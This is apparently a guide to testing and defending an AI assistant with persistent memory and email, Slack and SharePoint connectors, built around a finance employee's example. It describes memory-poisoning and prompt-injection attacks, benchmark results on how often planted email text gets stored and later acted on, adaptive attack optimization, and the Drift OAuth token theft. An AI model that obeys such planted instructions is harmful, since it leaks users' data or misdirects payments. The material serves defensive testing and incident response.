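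Colleagues can also pool their approvals, so that once enough of them have accepted an entry, it needs no further confirmation. In a simulation of 120 users, this reduced the number of approvals required from each user by 38%. If honest reviewers catch poisoned entries at least 60% of the time and the attacker controls no more than two accounts, requiring ten approvals keeps the chance that a poisoned entry passes in one attempt to at most 0.9%. The catch rate could fall below 60% if, for example, everyone on a finance team trusted the same convincing email.

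### A setting for Maya

The company should turn off memory for Maya's assistant once she has reviewed and deleted what it has stored. It should also turn off searches of past conversations, which can bring back the same text. Maya can type her preferences into standing instructions, and the assistant should take supplier bank details from the finance team's verified records every time.

In Copilot, turning off the administrator's switch also disables the custom instructions that users type. To keep those instructions, the company would have to leave the switch on and rely on Maya to turn off saved memories and chat history herself.

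There are good reasons to keep memory on. Without it, the assistant will forget the negotiating plan it proposed last week, and Maya will have to explain the background again. She would lose less than the benchmark's drop in mean utility from 99% to 18% suggests, because most of its tasks test recall. She might also switch to a personal assistant that remembers everything and that the company can't see.

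Turning off memory doesn't stop an email from hijacking the assistant within a single session, either. If the assistant looks up account numbers in Maya's mailbox instead of the verified records, it may find the attacker's message each time.

If the vendor can enforce source labels outside the model, the company could reasonably turn memory back on. It should then keep trusted and untrusted entries apart, give each supplier a separate store, and require Maya's confirmation before an outside fact affects a payment or a message. In Motwani's test, confirmation added one exchange for each new fact, which may bother Maya less than an assistant that remembers nothing.

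## Test the connected agent before release and after changes

A vendor may promise that memory is off, or that software outside the model enforces source labels. Maya's company can check these promises by planting a harmless instruction in test data and watching what the assistant does with it over several sessions. The company should test the complete assistant with the settings Maya will use, because the model, the memory system and the connectors all affect the result.

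### Build a copy with nothing real in it

A planted instruction that works in Maya's real account could send out a real contract, so the test needs its own accounts in all four systems.

For SharePoint, Microsoft describes a sandbox tenant, which has its own settings, administrators and set of Microsoft services. Microsoft also advises developers to register a test application separately from the production one. Slack's *Developer sandboxes* describes a similar environment, whose basic version is free. For Gmail, the company can create users in a separate Workspace account. The invoice API needs a test copy with no connection to the payment system. If the assistant runs on the vendor's servers, the company should get the vendor's permission before testing.

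Everything in these accounts should be invented, including a finance employee, a few colleagues and two suppliers. Each file and message should contain a unique marker, such as a made-up project name. If that name appears in an outgoing email, the tester knows which file or message leaked. Outgoing mail should reach only mailboxes that the company controls.

### Run the test

1. **Save a clean starting point.** Run some ordinary sessions so that memory holds normal entries, then copy the memory. Start every trial from this copy. If the product doesn't allow copying, create a new test user for each trial.
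2. **Plant one item in a supplier's email.** In some trials this can be a harmless instruction, such as a request to end every brief with the name of a tree. In others it can be a request to copy briefs to a second test mailbox, or a false bank account number.
3. **Have the assistant read the email during a normal task.** It should fetch the email through the real Gmail connector.
4. **Compare the memory before and after the session.** Look for reworded and partial versions of the planted text as well as exact ones.
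5. **Delete the email and start a new session.** Assign ordinary tasks that don't mention memory, some related to the planted item and some not. Include occasional tasks such as the month-end report, because some planted entries have no effect until then.
6. **Record what the assistant retrieves and does.** The retrieved entries are in the text the model receives. The actions are in the test mailboxes, Slack and the API's log.
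7. **Repeat the tasks without the planted item.** This control shows which errors the assistant makes anyway.

*MemPoison* shows why a clean control is useful. GPT-5 answered correctly in 97% of clean runs but gave the attacker's answer in 67% of poisoned runs, so ordinary mistakes can't explain the poisoned results.

The assistant's own account of what it did is unreliable evidence. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. It counted an attack as successful only if the stored memory and the records of the receiving services confirmed it. On average, the planted content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and led to the harmful result in 50.3%. A language model judged most of the evidence and agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time, so a company that uses an AI judge should have a person check a sample of its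 verdicts.

The wording of a stored entry matters too. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent reads about a temporary payment procedure and saves it without its end date. The entry looks accurate, but following it later would send a payment to an obsolete account.

The company should also test the controls outside the model with a script that attempts forbidden calls directly, as AuthBench does. Otherwise, a broken control could go unnoticed because the model happened to refuse every planted request.

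### Set the pass criteria first

A tester who sees two leaks in 300 trials may be tempted to decide that two is acceptable. The company should therefore write down its limits before the first trial. For Maya's assistant, they might be:

| Measurement | Required result |
|---|---|
| **Planted text in memory when memory is off** | Never |
| **Planted text stored as trusted when memory is on** | Never |
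| **A brief addressed to the second test mailbox, or a false account number in a brief or draft** | None in 299 different trials, enough to rule out a true rate above 1% with 95% confidence |
| **Forbidden calls from the script** | All refused |
| **Ordinary tasks with nothing planted** | At least 90% completed correctly |

The last row is included because an assistant that does nothing would pass all the others. An email to the second mailbox should count as a failure even if it only reaches the approval screen, since the test can't show whether Maya would notice the address on a busy day.

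Testers should report results separately for each kind of harm. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports an average attack success rate of 57% across five attacker goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files. The average hides differences in success rate between the goals and much larger differences in the damage they would cause.

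### How MemoryDojo follows a planted text

MemoryDojo, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, applies a similar procedure on a larger scale. It combines 97 tasks from AgentDojo in four domains (office work, Slack, banking and travel) into 155 trajectories, or sequences of sessions. Each trajectory has 3 to 60 task sessions, and the agent's memory and the state of its applications carry over from one session to the next. Of the trajectories, 93 stay within one domain, 31 mix all four, and the other 31 repeat the mixed ones after a long history of harmless conversations.

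The researchers added one planted text to one tool result, usually in the first session, and then let the ordinary tasks continue. The attacker's goal might be to send a particular email or transfer $10. They measured several rates:

- **Insertion rate:** the share of runs in which memory contains some form of the planted text after the session.
- **Retrieval rate:** the share of all later tasks for which the memory system supplies some form of that text.
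- **Action rate after retrieval:** the share of those retrievals in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.
- **Later-action rate:** the share of all later tasks in which the agent carries out the goal.

The later-action rate is the product of the two rates before it. For the memory system A-MEM, that gives

0.8984 × 0.2339 ≈ 0.21

so the attack affected about 21% of later tasks. For Mem0, the same calculation is 0.5670 × 0.1393, or about 7.9%. The insertion rate doesn't appear in the product because the retrieval rate already includes runs in which the agent saved nothing.

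These results are for GPT-5.6-Luna on trajectories within one domain:

| Memory system | Insertion | Retrieval | Action after retrieval | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected by optimized attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A-MEM** | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| **Graphiti** | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| **Letta** | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| **Mem0** | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
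| **Memora** | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

Graphiti and Mem0 have similar final rates for different reasons. Mem0 extracts facts from each session and often leaves out the planted text. Graphiti almost always stores it, but its search returns short facts about how things are related, and these may omit the instruction. A company that measured only what its agent saved would rate Graphiti among the worst of the five.

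### What optimized attacks changed

For the last column, a second model, GPT-5.6-Sol, revised the planted text over several rounds. It had a description of the memory system and tested each version in a separate environment with different tasks and tool names. The share of later tasks affected rose by about 2 percentage points for Graphiti and 31 for Letta, with the others in between. Letta retrieved the text only slightly more often, but GPT-5.6-Luna acted on it after 64% of retrievals, up from 24%.

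With A-MEM, the optimized text succeeded immediately in 19% of runs, compared with 25% for the original text, but it affected more than twice as many later tasks. A test that ended after the first session would have missed those later effects and made the optimized text seem weaker.

The planted text also spread into new entries. An agent that acts on a poisoned memory may save a record of what it did, and some systems rewrite old entries to include new information. Among the later tasks for which A-MEM supplied some form of the planted text, 40% received a newer copy, usually along with the original entry. Optimized attacks raised that share to 63%. The tester should therefore inspect the whole memory after every later session, not just the entry that the first session created.

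### What a long harmless history changed

The attack affected 14.3% of later tasks in Letta's mixed trajectories without the harmless histories, and none with them. These histories averaged 48 sessions. Older memories may have influenced what Letta promoted to the memory that is always in the agent's context.

Memora's rate fell only from 8.4% to 5.3% of later tasks. Because each run contained many tasks, 45% of its runs still included at least one successful attack. The per-run rate would matter more to Maya's company if a single leaked contract could do lasting damage, so the company should report both the per-task and per-run rates.

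The company should test the agent with both a nearly empty memory and a full one. A new employee's assistant has few other entries to retrieve instead of a malicious one, so testing only with a full memory could make the product look safer than it will be for that employee.

### Test every way the agent writes to memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* identifies four ways an agent saves information to memory, which it calls write channels. The agent may follow an explicit instruction to remember, apply a standing rule to save useful information, or summarize a conversation when the context fills up or the session ends. Some agents also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. A short test session might not trigger the last two, so some tests should include long conversations and complete workflows.

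The paper finds nine weaknesses in these channels, such as the lack of any check between the decision to save and the save itself. Its benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 malicious cases in six classes:

- Direct commands to save something.
- Commands that take effect when the user gives a common reply, such as "yes".
- Repeated claims that a summary is likely to keep.
- False facts that look like ordinary information.
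- Invented records of successful past tasks.
- Harmful steps that the agent saves as part of a procedure.

MPBench's "attack success rate" counts only writes to memory. Its "retrieval success rate" measures how often a saved entry affected a later response, so it corresponds to retrieval and action combined in MemoryDojo.

The researchers tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. On average, OpenClaw saved the planted content in 34% of cases, and 17% of the saved entries later had an effect. For Hermes, the figures were 67% and 65%. Multiplying the two rates within each class and averaging the results puts the share of planted content that was both saved and later had an effect at about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Because the model was the same, the gap comes from the software around it. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory at the start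 of every session, while OpenClaw searches memory only when the agent calls a search tool.

PromptArmor, the best of the four existing prompt injection defenses tested, detected 68% of these attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of the attacks with recognizable commands or repetition but only 42.5% of those that resembled legitimate content. Retraining or adapting three of the defenses for memory attacks modestly improved two and made PromptArmor slightly worse. A vendor's good score on ordinary prompt injection is therefore weak evidence that its product will keep a false account number out of memory.

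For email, Slack and web pages, MPBench gave the agent the malicious content directly and labeled it as untrusted. A real connector may not add that label, which is one reason for a company to test with its actual connectors.

### What zero successes prove

Suppose the company runs 60 trials and no attack succeeds. If the true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use the same reasoning for medical trials with no adverse events. At 95% confidence, the highest rate consistent with zero events in n trials is

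p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 trials, this is 4.9%, so an assistant could pass even if close to 5% of such attacks would succeed against it. If it then received 20 of them in a year, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one would succeed (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Solving the formula for n gives the number of clean trials the company needs:

| Highest acceptable rate | Trials with no successes |
|---|---|
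| **5%** | 59 |
| **1%** | 299 |
| **0.1%** | 2,995 |

These numbers are valid only if the trials are independent. Sixty repetitions of one email and one task show how consistently the assistant handles that case, but reveal little about other cases. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions, which is harder to estimate. Maya needs the second measure because her suppliers' emails will differ from the test emails.

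Letta's zero after a long history, for example, came from 31 trajectories, each run with four attacker goals, or 124 runs in total. If all 124 runs were independent, the upper limit would be 2.4%. If the four runs of each trajectory always had the same outcome, there would be only 31 independent trials and the limit would be 9.2%.

### Add an attacker who adapts

The formula also holds only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test, but a real attacker can keep changing an email until it works. CAISI tested an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then developed new attacks on some of the tasks, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had set aside. When they tried each of the five attacker goals 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

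Current models resist these older attacks much better, but adaptive attacks still succeed more often than fixed ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the study of twelve defenses mentioned earlier, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defenses that had done well on fixed tests, though on a small model.

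The company should therefore give someone a fixed number of attempts or days to break the assistant. This person should know how the memory works and see the result of each attempt, much as the Trojan Hippo researchers did when they refined their emails. An AI agent can do some of this work. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more resistant models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. The tester should therefore start with attacks that have beaten the more resistant models.

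A failed search for attacks is weak evidence of safety. *RAISED* (2026) reports that an automated attacker made no progress against most combinations of model and defense. The attacker learns from partial successes and had none in those cases, so the paper claims resistance only to fixed attacks. When an attack search fails, the company's test record should also state how many attempts the attacker made and what help it had.

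### When to test again

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| **Model** | All trials, including the adaptive attacks |
| **Memory system or its settings** | All memory trials, with both a nearly empty and a full memory |
| **Connector** | Trials that plant text in the new system, and trials that try to send data out through it |
| **Scope** | The script's forbidden calls, and trials in which the attacker's goal uses the new permission |

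A new model can make the result better or worse. Yang and colleagues tested the same optimized texts on several models. With Letta, the texts affected 46% of later tasks on GPT-5.6-Luna but only 5% on GPT-5.4-mini. With Memora, the rate rose from 30% to 49%. These tests changed both the agent and the model that manages its memory, as a vendor's product update might.

The effect of a new memory system depends on the agent that uses it. Chen and colleagues replaced the agents' built-in memory with Mem0. On OpenClaw, this reduced the rate of complete attacks by 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. On Hermes with the MiniMax-M3 model, the rate rose from 35% to 49%. Tests of Mem0 in another company's agent would therefore be a poor guide to its effect in Maya's agent.

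A new connector matters even if Maya rarely uses it, because all her connectors share one memory. In MemoryDojo's mixed trajectories, a text aimed at one domain also caused harmful actions during tasks in other domains with four of the five memory systems, though less often than in the target domain. With A-MEM, for example, harmful actions occurred in 3.5% of tasks in other domains, compared with 22% in the target domain.

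None of these benchmarks varied OAuth scopes, but a scope change is still a reason to retest. If an administrator restores `gmail.send` to the assistant, a planted request that previously produced only a draft can make it send an email without Maya's approval.

The company controls its scopes and connectors, but the vendor may replace the model or change how memory works without telling the company. The contract should require notice of either change. The company can also run a small set of trials every month, adding newly published attacks, and repeat the full test if the results change.

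## Detect misuse, revoke access and clean the memory

An assistant that passes its tests can still face an attack the tests didn't cover. The company then has to work out from its logs what went wrong, because token theft and memory poisoning need different repairs.

### What the logs show

A good first check is to compare the assistant's log of tool calls with the platform's log of requests that used the assistant's token. If Gmail received a request that matches no call in the assistant's log, someone else was probably using the token. If every request has a match, the assistant made them, and the investigator has to find out why.

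| | Token theft | Agent hijacking | Memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where requests come from** | Often an address the assistant has never used | The assistant's usual servers | The assistant's usual servers |
| **Software that sends them** | Often a script or an unfamiliar client | The usual connector | The usual connector |
| **Pattern** | Bulk queries, often across many kinds of record | A call that the user's request doesn't explain | The same, perhaps weeks after the attack |
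| **Matching call in the assistant's log** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Malicious text** | None needed | In something the agent read that session | In a memory the agent retrieved |

The comparison needs both logs, and Google records an application's calls only in its more expensive Workspace editions. An intruder who controls the vendor's servers could also send requests from the usual addresses and alter the vendor's log.

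### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is Salesloft's AI chat product for sales teams. Customers connected it to Salesforce, where they keep sales records and support cases, and some also connected it to their email. In 2025 an intruder stole the OAuth tokens for these connections.

The break-in began months before the thefts from customers. SecurityWeek reports that the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June, downloaded code and added a guest user. The intruder then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens. Google's report on the thefts, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), describes what happened next.

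| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| **August 8** | First known theft of Salesforce data |
| **August 9** | The intruder reads email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| **August 18** | Last known theft of Salesforce data |
| **August 19** | Salesloft issues its first alert |
| **August 20** | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's access and refresh tokens |
| **August 26** | Google publishes its report |
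| **August 28** | Google confirms the email access |

The intruder first counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a customer's Salesforce, then exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords, Amazon Web Services keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google concluded that the intruder's main goal was to collect such credentials. Support cases often contain them because customers paste them into requests for help.

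The intruder also deleted the query jobs used for the exports. This didn't affect Salesforce's logs, so customers could still see which queries had run.

Revocation came on August 20, 12 days after the first known theft. The intruder had read email on August 9, but it took until August 28 to confirm this. Salesloft had at first indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, so a company that had connected only its email might have done nothing. Google revoked the Drift Email tokens in response to the later finding, which suggests that they had stayed valid after August 20. When a vendor's tokens are stolen, customers should therefore revoke every connection to that vendor, including those the vendor believes are safe.

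The usual victim count comes from Austin Larsen, one of the Google analysts who wrote the report. He told CyberScoop, in *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". Salesforce spoke of a small number of customers, and Google hasn't published a count of confirmed victims. CyberScoop reports that Google kept its estimate after discovering the email access, and that one victim may have been a former Drift customer. A company should therefore revoke an assistant's tokens when it stops using the assistant, without waiting for news of a breach.

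In *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident*, Foulger (2026) traces the theft through the logs of two customers of Darktrace, a security company. On August 17, an account at the first customer logged in through Drift from a rare address while its user was active elsewhere. Many Salesforce requests followed, including a bulk query and a deletion. At the second customer, a day later, the sequence from login to deletion took less than a minute. Darktrace's software recommended disabling the user, but the customer had set it to wait for a person's confirmation. Nobody can review an alert in under a minute, so a company that wants to interrupt such a theft has to let software suspend the connection automatically and accept some false alarms.

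Google's list of the intruder's IP addresses includes Amazon and DigitalOcean servers and exit points of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. An assistant's vendor may well use Amazon's cloud too, so an alert for "unknown cloud provider" could miss an intruder using Amazon's servers. An alert for any IP address not on a list of the vendor's exact addresses would work better.

The breach that reached Vercel through Context.ai in 2026 also began with stolen tokens. In June 2026 an intruder used the integrations of Klue, a market research platform, to reach its customers' Salesforce data. The customers included security companies, according to Millward's *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (2026). SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) reports that Microsoft has since added near-real-time detection of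 suspicious OAuth activity to one of its security products.

### Record the request, the content and the memory together

None of these warning signs would appear if an email hijacked Maya's assistant. Gmail's log would show the usual client sending one message with a valid token. An investigator could recognize the misuse only by knowing what Maya asked for and what the assistant read before it acted.

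The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, lists the fields to save in CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). They include the time, the identity, the prompt, the output, the model version, the documents retrieved and the tools called, with a session ID that connects them. For an agent with memory, the record should also contain each entry it retrieved or saved. A complete record of the false preference about Maya's briefs might look like this:

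| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| **Request** | Maya asks for a brief on supplier B |
| **Content read** | Five emails from supplier B and a contract |
| **Memory used** | A preference for copying briefs to an outside address, saved three weeks earlier in a session that read supplier A's email |
| **Action** | The assistant sends the brief to Maya and to the outside address |

The emails and the contract are harmless, and Maya's request is ordinary. The investigator can use the third row to explain the fourth and to identify the earlier session to examine next.

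The company has to save the model's original output, because the model may respond differently if someone repeats the prompt later. It also has to keep the records long enough to trace problems that appear months later. If a false account number in memory first affects a quarterly payment, nobody will be able to find out how it got there if the company deleted the records after 30 days. These records contain the text of private emails and files, so they need their own tight access controls.

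### Respond in order

The order of the response matters, because some repairs destroy evidence and others fail if the company does them too early.

1. **Pause the agent.** Stop its sessions and scheduled tasks, but don't delete anything. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man recommends containment that the company can reverse and that stops ongoing harm first.
2. **Preserve the logs and memory.** Copy the session records, the whole memory, the platforms' logs and the list of current grants. CoSAI counts resetting the memory as containment and advises making forensic copies before any such step.
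3. **Revoke the refresh and access tokens at every provider.** Disconnecting the assistant from Gmail does nothing to its Slack token.
4. **Replace secrets in exposed content.** Search everything the attacker could have read for passwords and keys, as the Drift intruder did, and replace them.
5. **Remove poisoned entries and their copies.** Delete the email or file that planted them too, or the assistant may read it again.
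6. **Restore the service in stages.** Begin with tasks in which the agent can read but can't send.
7. **Reconnect with narrower consent.** Approve only the scopes the agent needs, instead of repeating the old grant.

If a thief is using the token, pausing the agent will not stop them, so the company should revoke the token at once. The platforms' logs will still be there afterward.

Revocation also can't undo what has already happened. Zhou and Zhang point out that it blocks future reads but can't recall information that someone has received or cancel a request already submitted to another service. If the hijacked assistant created a payment request at 8:55, revoking its token at 9:00 leaves the request in the queue. The finance team has to find such requests and cancel them one by one. If a request timed out and nobody knows whether it succeeded, the team has to check with the service it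 was sent to.

Data stolen from a finance department may also be useful for fraud. Someone who has read Maya's correspondence could write a convincing message about a new account number. *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, the law firm McDermott's advice to clients, recommends telling customers in writing how the company will announce any change to its bank details and how they can confirm it.

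### Why an access token can outlive its revocation

Microsoft's access tokens can keep working after an administrator revokes the refresh token, because each access token is signed and contains its own permissions and expiry time. SharePoint can check the signature and expiry time without contacting Entra, so it may never receive notice of the revocation. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), from the security company ERNW, puts the delay between revocation and loss of access at up to 90 minutes.

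Continuous access evaluation (CAE) can close this gap. With Maya's assistant it would work as follows:

1. The assistant requests a SharePoint token and declares that it can handle CAE.
2. An administrator revokes Maya's refresh tokens.
3. Entra notifies SharePoint.
4. The next time anyone presents the access token, SharePoint rejects it, even though it hasn't expired.
5. The assistant returns to Entra, which asks Maya to log in again.

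Entra also sends a notice when someone disables or deletes the account, changes its password or turns on multifactor authentication, or when Microsoft's software rates the user as high-risk. Microsoft warns that notices can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. In ERNW's tests, SharePoint usually cut off access within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange, Microsoft's mail service, often took up to five minutes. Microsoft Graph, which many applications use to reach SharePoint files, took from a few seconds to several minutes. These times are rough because ERNW made only three measurements of each combination.

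Coverage is a bigger problem than speed. ERNW examined tokens for 740 Microsoft services and found that only 33 (about 4.5%) supported CAE. *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens*, guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, treats Microsoft 365 access tokens as impossible to revoke. That is still the safe assumption for any token unless the company has confirmed that CAE covers it.

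The application has to ask for CAE each time it requests a token, and ERNW found that even Microsoft's own applications often didn't. A thief with a working refresh token can request an ordinary access token, which CAE can't cut off. Maya's company can check Entra's sign-in logs, which show whether each token used CAE.

CAE can make a stolen token last longer. Because Microsoft expects to revoke these tokens after certain events, it lets them last up to 28 hours instead of about one. A thief gets the extra time if nobody detects the theft and nothing the thief does triggers a notice. Only 7 of the 33 services issued such long tokens in ERNW's tests. An administrator can restore the usual lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes by setting any sign-in frequency in Entra's access policies.

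Maya's company can't add CAE to its own invoice API because Microsoft offers no public way for outside services to take part. The company can instead give the API's tokens very short lifetimes, such as the one minute used in the token-exchange standard's example.

Microsoft also notes that Entra can't end a session that an application has created for itself. If an intruder has logged in to the assistant's website as Maya, the vendor has to end that session separately.

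### Remove the poisoned entries and their copies

Marking a memory as wrong is often not enough. Many memory systems keep an outdated fact and label it invalid so that people can later see what information the agent had. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether five such systems keep invalid facts from reaching the agent. Each system held an old company policy that allowed a harmful action and a new one that prohibited it. They asked an ordinary question, gave the retrieved memories to one of nine models and recorded what the model did.

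Graphiti, with its default settings, returned the invalid policy in every scenario and ranked it above its replacement. Mem0 did the same, but only after the researchers turned off a filter that is normally on. With these two systems, the models took the harmful action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). Telling the models to disregard outdated facts reduced this only to 37.2%, because nothing in the text showed which policy was outdated. When the software removed invalid entries before the models saw them, no model took the harmful action.

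These were the company's own old policies, not an attacker's entries, but a team that corrects a poisoned entry would create the same situation. Correcting it in conversation is even less reliable. When Shen and colleagues gave the systems plain text that contradicted the old policy, three of the five never marked that policy invalid and kept both versions. Maya shouldn't rely on telling her assistant that an address is wrong. She or an administrator should delete the entry and then check that it is gone.

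Deleting the poisoned entry may leave copies, since planted text can spread into newer entries. The team should search the whole memory, including summaries and past conversations, for the outside address or account number. It should then look for entries the agent saved in any session that retrieved the poisoned one.

*memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory systems, compares seven ways to clean a memory that contains 30 poisoned entries. It scores each with

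RC = H(ER, UR) × RR

where ER is the share of the poison removed, UR is the share of useful memory kept, RR measures whether the poison stays away, and H is the harmonic mean. If a method removed 80% of the poison, kept 90% of the useful memory and let nothing return, it would score about 0.85. Doing nothing scores zero, and so does deleting everything.

The best method deleted every entry from an untrusted source and scored 0.64. A scanner for malicious content scored 0.036, barely better than doing nothing, because the planted facts looked plausible. No automatic method could remove an instruction embedded in a genuine entry from a trusted source without also destroying the genuine part, so a person has to edit those entries. The benchmark is small, and its creators also built the memory format it favors, but the scanner's poor result is consistent with the earlier tests of filters.

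*MemAudit* (2026) can begin only after someone has noticed a harmful action. It estimates how much each memory entry contributed to that action, looks for entries that fit poorly with the rest of the memory, and ranks the suspects for removal. It needs no list of known poisoned entries, and removing the suspects substantially reduced attack success in its tests. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes a method that gently probes the memory to expose poisoned entries and then makes the agent forget them.

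The scoring in *memorywire* gives a complete wipe no credit, but a wipe is probably the best choice for Maya. Her memory contains little more than preferences, which she can retype in a few minutes. A wipe would do far more harm to an agent that has collected repair procedures for a year.

### What the attacker keeps

Stopping the token and cleaning the memory are separate repairs, so there are four possible outcomes:

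| | Memory cleaned | Memory not cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| **Token revoked** | The attacker keeps data already copied and any secrets nobody has replaced | The attacker also keeps a poisoned entry that can take effect once the agent is reconnected |
| **Token not revoked** | A thief with a copy of the token can still read and act directly, but the old entry can't steer the agent | The attacker can still steer the agent through its memory, and a thief can also use the token directly |

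If the attacker only hijacked the agent and never had a copy of the token, cleaning the memory ends the attack even without revocation. The company usually can't be sure of this on the first day, so it should revoke the token anyway.

The upper right outcome is only a partial recovery, even though the outgoing copies have stopped and the logs show nothing unusual. The assistant still remembers the old preference. When Maya reconnects it, Google's consent screen doesn't show this memory, and the assistant can follow the preference again using a new token that no attacker has seen.

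An investigator who sees only the second incident may conclude that someone has stolen the new token and revoke it too, which would start the cycle again. The company should therefore clean the memory before it lets anyone reconnect. Narrower consent helps if the team misses an entry, because without `gmail.send` the assistant can't send the copy itself.

### Maya's assistant hour by hour

In this example, the company hasn't made any of the changes recommended earlier. The assistant can send email without approval, uses Maya's Slack token and a shared key for invoices, and has memory turned on. At 9:00 on a Monday, Maya finds an email in her Sent folder with a meeting brief, addressed to someone she doesn't know.

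| Time | What the company does | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| **9:00** | Maya reports the message, and an administrator finds the matching call in the assistant's log | Receive the next brief |
| **9:15** | The administrator pauses the assistant, and the finance team holds the payment requests it created | Use the tokens directly, if there was also a theft |
| **9:30** | The team copies the memory, the session records, the four systems' logs and the list of grants | The same |
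| **10:30** | Administrators revoke the Gmail, Slack and Microsoft tokens and replace the shared invoice key | Use a stolen Microsoft access token until as late as noon |
| **12:00** | The team checks for requests made after 10:30, then searches the leaked briefs for passwords and bank details | Use any secret that nobody has replaced yet |
| **2:00** | The team deletes the memory, the saved conversations and the supplier's original email | Use the data already copied |
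| **4:00** | Testers repeat the attack in the test accounts | The same |
| **Tuesday** | Maya reconnects with narrower scopes and memory off | Send a new malicious email |

The matching call at 9:00 indicates hijacking but doesn't rule out theft as well, so the team still revokes all four credentials and compares the complete logs later.

The 10:30 step affects other people. Replacing the shared key stops the two reporting programs until each gets a key of its own. Revoking Maya's Microsoft refresh tokens makes her log in again on every device. If an administrator instead disables her account and then restores it, Microsoft warns that SharePoint typically takes another 15 minutes to recognize the account and Exchange takes 35 to 40.

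The session records show that the assistant saved the preference three weeks earlier, so the team looks for every brief the assistant has sent since. The team also checks whether supplier A's email went to Maya's colleagues. If it did, their assistants may have saved the same preference, and the team needs to run the same search for each one.

### Check that the recovery worked

The first check is whether the old credentials have stopped working. The vendor can use the old tokens to make one harmless request to each system, and every request should fail. The team should also search the logs for requests that succeeded with those tokens after they were revoked. For SharePoint, the team should wait until the last access token is certain to have expired, because a token without CAE may pass the check at 10:35 and still be valid.

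The second check is to try to reproduce the original attack, which CoSAI recommends doing before the system returns to service. In the test accounts, the team can load a copy of the old memory and confirm that a request for a brief triggers the outside message. It then makes the same request with the cleaned memory. Without the first run, the lack of a message in the second might only mean that the test had failed to recreate the conditions for the attack. The team should also try infrequent tasks such as the month-end report.

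The team should also look for other ways the intruder could get back in. The Drift intruder had added a guest user to Salesloft's GitHub account, and revoking the OAuth tokens would not remove that user. In Maya's case, the equivalent might be a mail filter that forwards messages, a new Slack webhook or an unfamiliar API key.

CoSAI advises a period of closer monitoring after reconnection and a review within one to two weeks. For Maya, the monitoring should last at least until she has done each of her regular tasks once. If she pays some suppliers only once a quarter, someone should check the first payment request for each of them against the verified bank records.

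### When memory has no record of origin

All of this is much harder if the memory consists of short notes without dates or sources. A note may contain a supplier's account number without showing whether Maya typed the number or the assistant copied it from a stranger's email.

The team then can't delete everything from untrusted sources, the method that scored best in *memorywire*. Restoring a backup is also risky, because the team needs a copy from before the attack and can't choose one without knowing when the attacker's text arrived. An old backup would lose more useful entries and might still contain that text.

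The team can check some entries without knowing their origin. It can compare an account number with the finance team's verified records and ask Maya whether she wants her briefs copied to someone. This doesn't work for vague entries, such as a note that one supplier is especially reliable. Maya may not remember whether she said that, and there is no record to check it against, so deleting such entries is safer than guessing.

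A complete wipe removes doubt about the assistant's future behavior, but the briefs it has already written may still be wrong. If the team can't date the false entry, it can't tell which of the past year's briefs relied on it, and Maya may have made decisions based on some of them.
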